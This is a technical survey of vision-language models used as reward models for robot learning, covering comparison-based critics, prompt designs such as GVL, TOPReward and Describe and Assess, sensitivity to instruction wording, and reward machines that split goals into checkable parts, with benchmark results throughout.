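Real failures rarely come with a progress score, so ROBOMETER learns from them through comparisons. Liang and colleagues trained it on RBM-1M, just over a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot. About 13% of the recordings come from collections that mix successes and failures, and nearly three-quarters of that 13% are simulated.

The model, built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, takes an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. It estimates progress and success for every frame of the first video only. The training loss is the sum of one term each for preference, progress and success:

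L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ

L_pref is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the better video. L_prog compares the model's progress estimate, a distribution over ten bins between 0 and 1, with the target t/T, which is split between the two nearest bins. L_succ compares the model's success predictions with the yes-or-no labels, using weights that keep the many unfinished frames from dominating the few finished ones. A failure without a grade has no L_prog term but still trains the model through L_pref.

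Each comparison pairs a success with a failure at the same task, a video of the requested task with a video of another task, or a demonstration with a rewound copy. The network receives both videos together, so it can compare them directly. Using the Bradley–Terry approach instead, which scores each video separately, lowered the ranking measure, Kendall's tau, from 0.64 to 0.33. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs.

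Liang and colleagues measured what each ingredient added, using new recordings from scenes outside the training data, some of them with kinds of robot that the training data did not include:

| Training | Kendall's tau | Gap in final reward, success minus failure | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| With comparisons, no failed recordings | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| With comparisons and failed recordings | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.94 |

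Failed recordings helped, but the comparisons alone helped more. VOC, which uses only successful recordings, barely changed when either was added. In the LIBERO simulator, the failed recordings mattered more, raising tau from 0.74 to 0.92. Liang and colleagues made the LIBERO failures by adding random noise to demonstrations, so the test failures probably resembled those in training.

The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47 on the same ranking test. Robometer's method scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so its lead comes partly from the method and partly from its larger dataset. On a real robot arm, training on Robometer's rewards raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward, which often gave top grades for picking up the wrong object. The problem persists with Robometer. In *CriticHack* (2026), training a simulated policy on either model's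 rewards increased both successes and wrong-object failures.

### Success and failure from the same starting state

Even a million recordings may not include the small errors of one particular policy. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) collect those errors on purpose. Their critic is a VLM that takes two images and a task description and predicts which image shows more progress. It is meant to help a robot choose between possible actions when a gripper misaligned by one millimetre can determine the outcome.

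They run a policy several times from the same starting state. The policy's actions are partly random, so some runs succeed and others fail. A run needs only one label, success or failure, and the method then builds two kinds of image pair. Write Sₜ for the image at step t of a successful run and Fₜ for the image at step t of a failed run from the same start:

- In a success–success pair, (Sₜ, Sₜ₊ₗ), the second image comes l steps later in the same run, where l is 4, 8, 12 or 16.
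- In a success–failure pair, (Fₜ, Sₜ), the two images come from the same step of different runs.

Both kinds get the label +1, which means that the second image shows more progress. Swapping the images changes the label to −1. The loss is the average, over all pairs in the training set D, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the critic c gives to the correct label y:

L = −(1/|D|) Σ log c(y | v₁, v₂)

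where v₁ and v₂ are the two images.

The shared start keeps the critic from learning a shortcut. If the mug stood near the sink in most successful runs and near the stove in most failed ones, the critic could learn to prefer any image with a mug near the sink. When both runs begin with the mug in the same place, its starting position can't explain the label, and the remaining differences come mostly from what the robot did.

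The labels are still noisy. At step 0 the two images are practically identical, yet one counts as better. A failed run may also be ahead of the successful one until it goes wrong, but all its earlier images count as worse. The advantage is that nobody has to grade individual frames.

Sudhakar and colleagues first tested the critic in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, on eight tasks such as moving an object from the sink to the counter. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5-VL model with 7 billion parameters on about 21,000 pairs per task. They also used recordings of real robots doing eight other tasks, including slicing an apple, and kept 10 of the 50 starting states per task for testing. They compared the critic with methods including ROVER, which prompts a VLM to divide a video into subtasks, and ProgressLM, a VLM trained to estimate progress.

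| Accuracy on image pairs | RoboCasa | Real robots | Tasks not in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54.7% | 55.4% | – |
| ProgressLM | 61.0% | 61.5% | 59.1% |
| ROVER | 72.1% | 62.9% | 53.3% |
| Critic trained on successes only | 88.6% | – | – |
| Critic trained on successes and failures | 93.6% | 90.0% | 74.0% |

Gemini 3 was barely more accurate than guessing, which gives 50%. Most of the critic's advantage came from learning to compare images of these tasks, since training on successes alone gave 88.6% accuracy. But the average understates the value of training on failures, because many of the pairs contain no failure. On success–failure pairs, the critic trained only on successes was 26% less accurate.

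The critic's advantage was largest for frames close together in time. The earlier methods averaged 73% on RoboCasa when frames were more than seven seconds apart, but only 56% when they were one to five seconds apart, while the new critic lost only 2%. A progress score that can tell the start of a task from the end can therefore be nearly useless for choosing the next movement.

On the real-robot recordings, accuracy ranged from 76% for turning a mug upright to 100% for cleaning a litter box. These recordings paired runs by two or three different policies, so the method doesn't strictly require both runs to come from one policy. On the six tasks outside the training data, which involved doors, a drawer and a tap, the critic had the highest average accuracy, but it reached only 65.5% on opening a double door, behind both ROVER and ProgressLM.

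When the critic is used on a robot, the policy proposes 100 action sequences and the program keeps five that differ widely. A video model predicts the image at the end of each sequence, the critic compares all ten pairs, and the robot carries out the sequence that wins most often. With the critic, success rose from 23 to 32 of 50 trials at stacking a cup on a block, from 11 to 16 at picking up a Lego brick, and from 6 to 8 at putting a brick in a bowl, an average gain of 11 percentage points. With a critic trained only on successes, the robot succeeded in 12 and 6 trials on the two Lego tasks. That fits the argument for training on failures, although differences of four and two trials in 50 could easily be chance.

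Across 18 simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 43.6% to 49.5%. The simulator rendered the result of each action, so the critic didn't need a video model to predict it. On the real robot, the video model's predictions were sometimes wrong, for instance when the video showed a successful grasp but the real one failed. Generating the videos was also slow, taking about 25 seconds for five videos on eight high-end processors.

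### The cost of a policy's own failures

Because policies fail in different ways, Sudhakar and colleagues want to train the critic on failures from the policy it will evaluate. This requires running the policy many times before training the critic, and putting every object back in the same place between runs. For the simulated tasks, they ran the policy five times from each of 50 starting states. On a real robot, 250 runs at two minutes each, including the reset, would take more than eight hours per task. Training the policy further changes how it fails, so the critic may then need new examples.

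The method also needs examples of both success and failure, and a very good or very bad policy produces too few of one or the other. When moving objects from the sink to the counter, the policy failed in only 28 of 250 runs, and adding the critic lowered its success rate from 88.8% to 75.7%. The critic raised the success rate on all seven tasks in which successes and failures each made up at least a third of the runs. Among ten tasks with a more lopsided record, it helped on five and hurt on five. Scarce examples may not fully explain this pattern, because tasks of medium difficulty also leave the most to gain from choosing well.

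Sudhakar and colleagues relaxed their own requirement on the real robot. A person steered the arm to demonstrate the failures, and performance on one task improved clearly with only 11 of them.

*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compared four ways to collect failures. An operator can guide the arm through a failure by hand and replay it for the camera, which takes the most time. The other three are running the policy, filming a person failing at the task with bare hands, and scripting failures in a simulated copy of the scene. The study adapted Robometer with five or ten recordings per task from each source, then used each adapted version to train a policy on three tasks with a real arm. The policies' average success rate was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73% with the adapted versions. Hand-guided failures gave the best results, but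 human video and simulation came close.

The original Robometer was particularly harmful on a cup-stacking task, where training on its rewards cut the policy's success rate from 45% to 5%. Some cups were already stacked at the start, so it scored the task as about half complete before the robot had moved anything. All the adapted versions had also seen successful demonstrations of the tasks, and no robot was trained with a version adapted on successes alone, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the scene. The comparison between sources of failures is fairer because the successes were the same throughout, and it suggests that failures needn't come from the policy being judged.

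Other work tries to get more use out of a small number of real failures. *FailureGen* (2026) uses a video model to transfer the motion of a recorded failure into recordings of successful runs. With these videos added to the real data, a failure detector found 33 of 36 failures instead of 28. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) reports that using a reward model trained on varied failures raised policy success from 38.0% to 50.6% on five simulated tasks.

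Training on more failures of one kind may not help a model recognize another kind. According to the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, VLMs notice a dropped object far more often than an object in the wrong place. A drop is a visible movement, but recognizing a wrong destination requires comparing it with the instruction. The survey doesn't settle which labels each kind of failure needs, but it suggests progress targets that can decrease, labels for the cause of a failure, and explicit constraints for errors that no movement reveals.

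## The view that the question put to the model matters most

A VLM may be able to recognise failures but still answer badly because the question was a bad one, whereas training on failures assumes that it can't yet recognise them. In tests by Chen and colleagues, who developed TOPReward, a Qwen3-VL model with 8 billion parameters had a VOC of 0.22 when it wrote down progress percentages for shuffled frames. The same model had a VOC of 0.87 when they instead took the progress estimate from the probability of a single word. People who favour this approach look for what is wrong with the usual question and ask a different one. Most of them change the form of the answer or the steps that lead to it, but researchers have also cropped the image, optimised the instruction on demonstrations, and compared questions about pairs with questions about sequences, as in RRM-Bench-1K.

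### Comparing two images instead of scoring one

A VLM that has to score a single image has no fixed scale to go by. It might give a half-open drawer 0.3 in one image and 0.6 in another that looks almost the same. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, ask instead which of two images is closer to the goal, and fit a reward to the answers. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts in a simulator, and the program stores an image of each state.
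2. The program draws random pairs of stored images. For each pair, the VLM first compares in writing how well the two images meet the goal. It then gets its own comparison back and answers 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, or −1 if it sees no difference.
3. The program discards the −1 answers and fits a small reward network to the rest, using the Bradley–Terry model.
4. The updated network recomputes the rewards of all stored experience, and the policy trains on them.

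The wording is the same for every task apart from the description of the goal.

Wang and colleagues tested a VLM's comparisons between images on seven simulated tasks: balancing the pole in CartPole, opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal, sweeping a cube into a hole, folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling. The alternatives were written scores from the same VLM, similarity rewards from CLIP and two related models, and preferences computed from the simulator's true reward. The VLM's comparisons led to better policies than written scores or similarity rewards on every task, and they matched or beat preferences from the true reward on every task except cloth folding. CLIP solved only CartPole. On the drawer task, the network trained on written scores always output zero, probably because the VLM had scored most images as 0.

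The robot swept the cube better when trained on the comparisons than when trained on the true preferences. Wang and colleagues suspect that the hand-written reward caused the difference, because it includes a bonus for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

The method is weakest where success and failure look alike. When Wang and colleagues grouped image pairs by how much they differed in true progress, the VLM made more mistakes and gave more "no difference" answers on the closest pairs. A policy can still learn from such labels if enough of the random pairs are easy, but the labels provide little guidance for the final small movements that complete a task.

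Factors other than the question also helped. For the drawer, ball and cube tasks, Wang and colleagues made the robot invisible in the images to focus the VLM on the object. For the cloth task, they replaced Gemini Pro with GPT-4V because Gemini judged the cloth images poorly. The written comparison still seemed to matter, since leaving it out lowered performance on three of the four tasks where they tested this.

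### Goals in Minecraft

Some goals can't be captured by giving each image a single number, because the images can't be ranked from worst to best. If an agent must keep moving clockwise around a closed loop, for example, each position should earn more than the one before it, so after a full circle the starting point would have to earn more than itself. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen and colleagues found that an agent failed at this task when rewarded for single states but learned it when rewarded for changes between states.

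Their method uses the VLM's answers to train two networks. One scores single images, as in RL-VLM-F. The other takes two images and estimates the probability that the first is closer to the goal. During policy training it compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier, in both orders. Let p⁺ be the probability that the current image is better when it comes first, and p⁻ the probability that the earlier image is better when that one comes first. The relative reward is

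- +1 if p⁺ > 0.52 and p⁻ < 0.48
- −1 if p⁻ > 0.52 and p⁺ < 0.48
- 0 otherwise.

For example, if p⁺ is 0.7 and p⁻ is 0.6, the network favors whichever image comes first, so the reward is 0. The final reward is the average of the relative reward and the single-image score.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on six of the seven RL-VLM-F tasks, all except the cloth task, and on four goals in Minecraft, an open-world building and survival game: fight a spider, milk a cow, shear a sheep and hunt a cow. The agent saw the game in first person and began with the right tool and an animal nearby. These goals are less abstract than "build a shelter", the paper's example of an open-ended goal, because each ends in a definite event.

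To see how reliable the labels were, they gave ten models 100 image pairs per task. The second image was better in half of the pairs, so guessing gives 0.5. Results for seven of the models on the Minecraft tasks were:

| Accuracy of labels | Fight spider | Milk cow | Shear sheep | Hunt cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
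| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| CLIP | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| MineCLIP | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

MineCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further on Minecraft videos, but the extra training evidently didn't help here. With 100 pairs per task, differences of a few hundredths mean little, but Gemini was the only model that did well on all four tasks.

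Gemini's labels were good enough to train on. Agents trained with VLM-AR3L succeeded in 85% of attempts at fighting the spider (53% with RL-VLM-F), 95% at milking (50%), 70% at shearing (47%) and 52% at hunting (29%). On the milking task, they also beat agents trained with a hand-written reward for approaching the cow and collecting milk, which succeeded 38% of the time, even though Gemini had mislabelled about a fifth of the milking pairs. These figures come from three training runs per task and use the best saved policy from each, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

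Fitting a network to the VLM's answers seems to remove some of their noise. When Chen and colleagues had the VLM (here Phi-3.5) compare images at every step of policy training, the agents did worse than they did with the trained comparison network.

Changing the question had large but inconsistent effects. On the milking pairs, Phi-3.5 was right 90% of the time when it only had to say whether the second image was more likely to achieve the goal, but 58% of the time when it could choose either image or neither. Describing both images before comparing them raised the accuracy of MiniCPM-o, a small open model, from 53% to 82% on the spider pairs, but lowered Gemini's from 82% to 62%. No question was best for all models, and finding a good one for a given model required labelled image pairs, which someone with a new task may not have.

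### Hiding the order of the frames

A VLM that sees a whole video can score frames by their order, since later frames usually show more progress. Ma and colleagues found that models given frames in order tend to output steadily rising progress percentages for any video, even a failed attempt. Scoring each frame alone removes this shortcut but makes the scores inconsistent. On recordings from Google's RT-1 robots, single-frame scores had an average value-order correlation (VOC) of −0.08.

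Generative Value Learning (GVL) gives the model the whole video with the frames shuffled. The prompt starts with the true first frame and states that the task is 0% complete. The model needs this frame to tell which way time runs, because many robot videos would look just as plausible in reverse. It then gets up to 30 shuffled frames and writes a short description and a completion percentage for each. Because it can refer to all the frames and to its earlier answers, the percentages are more consistent with one another. The program then puts the frames back in their original order to get the progress curve. On the RT-1 recordings, this method raised the average VOC to 0.74.

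Ma and colleagues ran GVL with Gemini 1.5 Pro on 1,000 recordings from the 50 datasets of Open X-Embodiment. When the goal was given as a sentence, GVL did much better than LIV, a CLIP-style model trained further to estimate progress, whose scores were no better than random. They also tested GVL on 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress or removing gears from a board. The median VOC was 0.12, but it rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one solved example of the same task. A recording of a person doing the task also helped.

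To detect success, Ma and colleagues accepted an attempt if its VOC was at least 0.5, because they expected the frames of a failed attempt to be hard to put in order. On six simulated tasks with roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, this method was 71% accurate, compared with 62% for asking the model whether the robot had succeeded. Giving the model one solved example raised the method's accuracy to 75%. When the frames were not shuffled, successes and failures had nearly the same distribution of VOC. But frames are also easy to order when a robot does the wrong task well. When Ma and colleagues paired videos from 13 tasks with every task description, the correct description gave the highest VOC for only nine tasks.

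GVL also depends on what the camera shows. Ma and colleagues used its scores to give more weight to useful actions when training policies for seven real tasks. The policies improved on four tasks, stayed the same on one and got worse on two, opening a drawer and removing gears. In both, the overhead camera's resolution was too low to show progress, which reordering the frames cannot fix.

A model's apparent skill can also depend heavily on what a test asks for. GPT-5 mini came close to the best specialised model on RoboRewardBench. But Liang and colleagues, who built Robometer, found that GPT-5 mini did markedly worse than both RoboReward models when it used GVL on unfamiliar recordings. They attribute the strong performance of large general models on RoboRewardBench to the benchmark's simple five-grade format.

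### Reading a probability instead of a number

GVL needs a model that follows a long instruction exactly and writes sensible numbers for dozens of frames, which many open models do badly. Chen and colleagues suspected that these models understand the videos well enough but can't express progress as a number, so TOPReward instead uses the log-probability the model assigns to "True". Computing it for longer and longer parts of the video, with the frames in their normal order, gives a progress curve that can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

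They chose "True" because its probability differed more between successes and failures than that of any other word they looked at. They also tried the probability of the whole instruction, but it worked less well. They think the presence of an apple makes the word "apple" more likely in "peel the apple", whether or not the robot has peeled anything.

Chen and colleagues compared TOPReward with GVL on 33 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, with 20 recordings from each:

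| VOC | GVL | TOPReward |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Robometer, which was trained on a million recordings, scored 0.84 on the same data. On the successful recordings in ManiRewardBench, a new test set of 130 real tasks on four robot platforms, TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.94 and Robometer scored 0.86.

Chen and colleagues also tested success detection on 150 successes and 129 failures, combining the rise in the model's preference for "True" over "False" during the video with its preference for "Yes" over "No" at the end. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.93 for Robometer and 0.73 for GVL. The average reward was also higher for correct instructions (−1.68, a probability of about 0.19) than for instructions from other tasks (−5.04, about 0.006).

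These are good results for a model without any robot training, but they depend heavily on the prompt's format. Chat programs wrap each question in a standard template that marks who is speaking. Adding this template cut TOPReward's VOC with Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.95 to 0.50 on three of the ManiRewardBench datasets, even though the question was the same. Google's interface always adds such a template, which may explain the poor result with Gemini. TOPReward also can't be used with the many commercial models that don't provide word probabilities.

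### Describing before judging

Even with shuffled frames or probability readings, a model told what the robot was supposed to do may respond as if the robot did it. Memmel and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They showed GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, said that the robot was unfolding it, and asked for a reward at each moment. The model wrote a program that measured how much the pixels changed between frames, which rewards any movement.

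Their method, Describe and Assess (D&A), separates what happened from whether it was right. Write o for the frames of the video and l for the instruction. The reward is

r = A(l, D(o, E(o, l)))

E, D and A are three separate requests, which can all go to the same VLM. In E, the model lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones. In D, it describes each frame, using the video and the list but not the instruction. In A, it works from the instruction and the description, without the video. It first writes down what the scene would look like if the task were complete, then scores each frame against that.

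Memmel and colleagues tested the parts separately with Gemini 3.7 Flash, on Robometer's test recordings from unfamiliar scenes. They measured how well the final scores ranked successes, partial successes and failures:

| Question | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Plain request for progress scores | 0.486 |
| With a definition of success | 0.561 |
| With a definition of success and a separate description, but no object list | 0.457 |
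| Full D&A | 0.626 |

Describing the scene without the object list worked worse than asking the plain question, because the descriptions omitted important objects or named them too vaguely. Hiding the task from the describer removes one bias, but the describer may then omit the detail the answer depends on, because nothing in the prompt calls for it.

D&A's own test set, D&A-Bench, has 27 successful and 27 failed attempts at 14 tasks for a two-armed robot, such as weighing out exactly 16 grams of coffee beans. With Gemini 3 Flash, D&A had a Kendall's tau of 0.67 and the plain question had 0.44. Robometer had 0.56, RoboReward 0.43, GVL 0.27 and TOPReward 0.24. However, the plain question had the highest VOC, 0.96.

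One task was to press the enter key, and success was visible only as a small change on the computer's screen. In the failed attempt, the gripper came close to the key but did not press it. D&A gave the successful attempt a high final score and the failed one a low score. Robometer scored the two similarly, and RoboReward accepted the failed attempt as a success.

D&A also worked as a reward on a real robot that had to put a banana in a bowl but kept grasping a toy ice cream cone. Training on D&A's scores raised the robot's success rate from 10% to 100% in about 90 minutes. With TOPReward, which gave high rewards for both objects, the success rate ended at 5%. This result is hard to reconcile with TOPReward's good results on mismatched instructions, unless those instructions were easier to tell apart than a banana and a cone being put in the same bowl.

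The gains from D&A may shrink as models improve. On RoboRewardBench, D&A with Gemini 3 Flash had an average error of 0.70 grades, compared with 0.92 for a plain question. D&A with GPT-6 Astra had an error of 0.63, the same as the older GPT-5.5 with a plain question at its highest reasoning setting. For this test, Memmel and colleagues also added the benchmark's grading scale and advice on telling a 3 from a 4 to the prompt. On Robometer's recordings, D&A and the plain question did about equally well with Gemini 4 Argon, though Memmel and colleagues suspect that the recordings were in this model's training data. D&A worked about as well with the Gemini models' reasoning set to low, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the gains on older models.

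The judge in D&A sees only a text description, so it can't recover a distance or an angle that the description leaves out. In one failed attempt at the coffee task, the robot stopped at 14.8 grams. The written analysis mentioned the shortfall, but the final progress score was 92%, which a user with a threshold of 0.9 would count as a success. D&A is also slow to use during training. It took between 24 and 58 seconds per recording with the four Gemini models that Memmel and colleagues timed.

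### Same recording, different wording

If a model's answer depends on the question, rewording the question without changing its meaning may also change the answer. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* (2026) with RoboRMBench, a set of 2,390 real-robot recordings with known progress and 21,673 checked paraphrases of the instructions, about nine per recording. Some paraphrases replace words, some change the sentence structure, and others rephrase the action and goal. A reliable reward model should give a recording the same score for every paraphrase of its instruction.

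Jeung and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompt could substantially change the progress score that many VLMs gave, or even change their judgement from failure to success. The problem affected both commercial and open models, and it got worse as the paraphrases differed more from the original wording. Neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced it. Specialised reward models trained on robot recordings were much more stable.

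A serious objection to relying on questions is that a carefully designed prompt may score well on a benchmark partly because its wording happens to suit the benchmark's instructions. Fitting a reward network to many answers, as RL-VLM-F does, can average out random mistakes, but every question in a training run contains the same description of the goal. If that description misleads the VLM, the mistakes are consistent and the network learns them.

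D&A-Bench partly addresses this view. Each task comes with ten versions of its instruction, and D&A ranked attempts better than the other methods across all of them. D&A's design should also make it less sensitive to wording, since the instruction affects the video description only through the list of objects. But an average over ten wordings doesn't measure how much a single recording's score varies between them. Gemini 3 Flash, D&A's default judge, also wrote nine of the ten versions, so D&A might do worse with instructions that people write themselves.

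Another remedy is to train the model for stability. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, in *reWordBench*, trained reward models for text to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrases. On a set of difficult chat examples, this roughly halved the loss of accuracy caused by changes to the input. Nothing in the method is specific to text, so it might work for VLMs too, but it would require retraining the model, which better questions were supposed to avoid.

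## The view that a goal should be split into checkable parts

A VLM asked about a whole task has to work out which steps matter, whether each one happened and in what order, however carefully the question is worded. People who favour explicit goal structure instead ask the VLM only small questions about what is visible, such as whether a drawer is open, and use an ordinary program to combine the answers into a reward. The case for this is strongest when the goal depends on past events.

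### A goal that no single image shows

Suppose an agent moves around a floor with coloured squares, and the instruction is "touch the blue square, then the red one, and never the green one". An image of the agent on the red square could come from a task that is finished, has barely begun or has already failed. Researchers call the reward for such a task non-Markovian because it depends on the history and not just on the current state. Standard reinforcement learning assumes the current state is enough.

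A reward machine solves this by adding a small record of the past. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, define a reward machine by these parts:

- a finite set of states, with one starting state and, optionally, an accepting and a rejecting state that end the attempt
- a set of propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about the scene
- a transition function, which gives the next state from the current state and the propositions that are true
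- a reward for each move from one state to another.

A separate labelling function outputs which propositions are true at each moment. For the coloured squares, the propositions are that the agent is on blue, on red or on green. The machine moves from "start" to "blue done" when the agent is on blue, and from "blue done" to "accept" when the agent is on red. The move to "accept" gives a reward of 1. If the agent is on green in either state, the machine moves to "reject". Otherwise the state stays the same.

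| Frame | Agent is on | State before | State after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bare floor | start | start | 0 |
| 2 | red | start | start | 0 |
| 3 | blue | start | blue done | 0 |
| 4 | bare floor | blue done | blue done | 0 |
| 5 | red | blue done | accept | 1 |

Frames 2 and 5 could be identical images, but only frame 5 earns a reward. If the agent had crossed the green square at frame 4, the attempt would have ended without a reward. The policy receives the machine's state along with the image, so it can learn to act differently before and after touching blue.

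### Videos that differ only in order

In 2024, Wybitul and colleagues tested whether VLMs could judge sequences without this kind of help. Their dataset, ViSTa, has more than 4,000 videos: over 3,000 from a simulated home, more than 900 of real scenes and 53 from Minecraft. Each video's difficulty level, from 1 to 8, is the number of actions it shows in sequence. The model scores each video against several descriptions, and the highest-scoring description counts as its answer.

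In tests, GPT-4o, CLIP and a smaller video model called ViCLIP all recognised objects well. CLIP and ViCLIP did worse on properties, such as whether a lamp was on, and on actions. GPT-4o described 16 frames, summarised them and then scored the summary against each description, but even it struggled with complex actions such as heating food.

The models had the most trouble with the order of actions. When the descriptions contained the same actions in different orders, CLIP and ViCLIP barely beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. GPT-4o did better, but its score began to fall after four actions and had dropped by about half at eight. When the descriptions differed in the actions themselves, CLIP did about as well with eight actions as with two, even though averaging its frames discards their order. A model can therefore do well on long videos by recognising objects, so only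 descriptions that differ solely in order can test whether it tracks order.

Later models have the same trouble to varying degrees. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) rearranged cooking videos so that, for instance, serving came before cooking. They asked which action came first, which came last or what the whole order was. People were right 94.9% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 69.1%, and GPT-5-nano 24.5%. Qwen2.5-VL scored 16.0% with 72 billion parameters and 20.4% with 7 billion, so size didn't help in that family. In tests that also included blank and unrelated videos, 56% to 70% of each model's errors matched the usual order of cooking. A reward model with this bias could give a robot credit for rinsing a cup before shelving it when the robot had shelved it first.

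These models date from 2025, and the best current ones may do better. A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, still showed little sign of using frame order in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026). On 105 questions about simulated collisions, it was right 37% of the time with the frames in order and 40% with them shuffled. Extra training raised these figures to 47% and 49%, so the correct order still gave no advantage. Some of the questions may not depend on order, though, because shuffled frames show the same objects and states.

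Two projects give the judging model a list of parts in advance. In *VaDar* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash answers yes or no for each of five sub-goals in soaking a pan. It gets a written criterion for each sub-goal and an instruction not to infer completion from the expected order. In *WorldGuide* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash gets a list of steps and reports which ones a video shows and which broke the required order. For a new task, someone would first have to write the list.

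### From a sentence to a reward machine

RM-VLM automates that work. Parac and Ardon use one model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, for both the language and the images:

1. The model reads the descriptions of all the tasks in an environment, together with a description of the scene, and writes a list of propositions.
2. For each task, it writes a small reward machine for every independent sub-goal. A program combines these into one machine.
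3. The model labels recorded images, one proposition at a time. For the grid and robot scenes, each query includes one reference image in which the proposition is true and one in which it is false.
4. A program runs the machine over the labels, and a policy trains on the resulting rewards.

In 114 of 120 runs, the generated machine was equivalent to one an expert had written. The other six were malformed, for example because two transitions applied at once. Splitting the task helped here as well. When the model had to write a single machine for the whole task, it failed all ten runs on each of three robot tasks whose sub-goals can be done in more than one order.

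The policies, however, were trained with the expert-written machines, so their results show how well the labels and the structure work but don't reflect any errors the model might make in writing the machine.

There were four tasks in each of three domains. GeoGrid is a drawn grid of 8 by 8 cells with coloured triangles and circles. OGBench-Scene is a simulated robot arm with a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube. MiniWorld-Pickup is a 3D room, seen in first person, where the agent collects coloured boxes and balls. The baselines were imitation of the recorded behaviour, Generative Value Learning (GVL), and a reward for success whenever the VLM judged the whole task complete. The table gives success rates for seven of the tasks:

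| Task | Imitation | GVL | Success question | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: red, green, then blue triangle | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Grid: red, blue, then green object, avoiding triangles | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Robot: open drawer and window | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Robot: close and lock both | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Robot: put cube in drawer | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
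| 3D room: red, green, then blue box | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| 3D room: ball, box, then another ball | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.93 |

RM-VLM had the highest success rate on all 12 tasks. In the grid and the 3D room, the baseline policies had their own memory, so a lack of memory can't explain why they did worse there.

Splitting a goal could help by keeping track of the past or by asking smaller questions, and another test in the grid separated the two. For "reach a triangle, then reach a circle", GVL's progress scores had a VOC of only 0.54, because its shuffled frames don't show whether the agent has already visited the triangle. The VOC rose to 0.88 when visited objects turned yellow, and to 0.99 when each recording was split at the triangle using the VLM's labels. Splitting "reach a red object or a triangle" into two questions raised the VOC only from 0.93 to 0.94. In this grid, the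 benefit came from keeping track of the past. Memory can't fully explain the benefit for the robot, because one image is enough to tell whether the cube is in the drawer. The narrower question or the reference images may have helped there.

### When a label is wrong

A false label can move the machine into the wrong state, and later correct labels may not bring it back. Parac and Ardon flipped 2% of the true labels at random in a grid task that involved visiting all six objects in order of colour. This put the machine in the wrong state in 46% of attempts, and the success rate fell from 0.98 to 0.55.

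To limit the damage, RM-VLM keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state of the machine. Let b(u) be the current belief in state u, and let M be the set of labels that the VLM reports. The new belief in state v is proportional to

Σᵤ b(u) Σ_L P(L | u) · [u → v under L] · P(M | L)

where L runs over the possible sets of true labels. The bracket is 1 if L moves the machine from u to v, and 0 otherwise. P(L | u) is how likely those labels are in state u before anyone looks at the image, and P(M | L) comes from the VLM's known error rates.

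Suppose the goal is to reach a red object, and the VLM detects each true proposition 90% of the time and wrongly reports each false one 5% of the time. Every object in the grid has both a colour and a shape, so a report of "red" without a shape must contain a mistake. The belief that the agent has reached the goal rises to only 6% if the VLM reports "red" alone, but to 84% if it reports "red" and "circle". The reward at each step is the change in the expected total reward, so a doubtful label gives only part of the reward for reaching the goal.

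With 2% of labels flipped, the belief raised the success rate from 0.55 to 0.79. For opening the drawer and window, it rose from 0.59 to 0.98, although that version's machine also had extra states for steps such as unlocking the drawer. Closing and locking both remained difficult, with a success rate of 0.53 compared with 0.97 using true labels. A different learning algorithm reached 0.92 with the same VLM labels, so some of that gap comes from how the policy learns. The method also needs some recordings with true labels to estimate the VLM's error rates.

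### Symbolic grids and rendered scenes

The VLM's labels were 99.6% accurate in the drawn grid and 85.7% in the robot scenes. The earlier results would suggest the opposite, since CLIP needed realistic textures before it could guide the car in MountainCar, and the models Wybitul and colleagues tested did better on real videos than on simulated ones.

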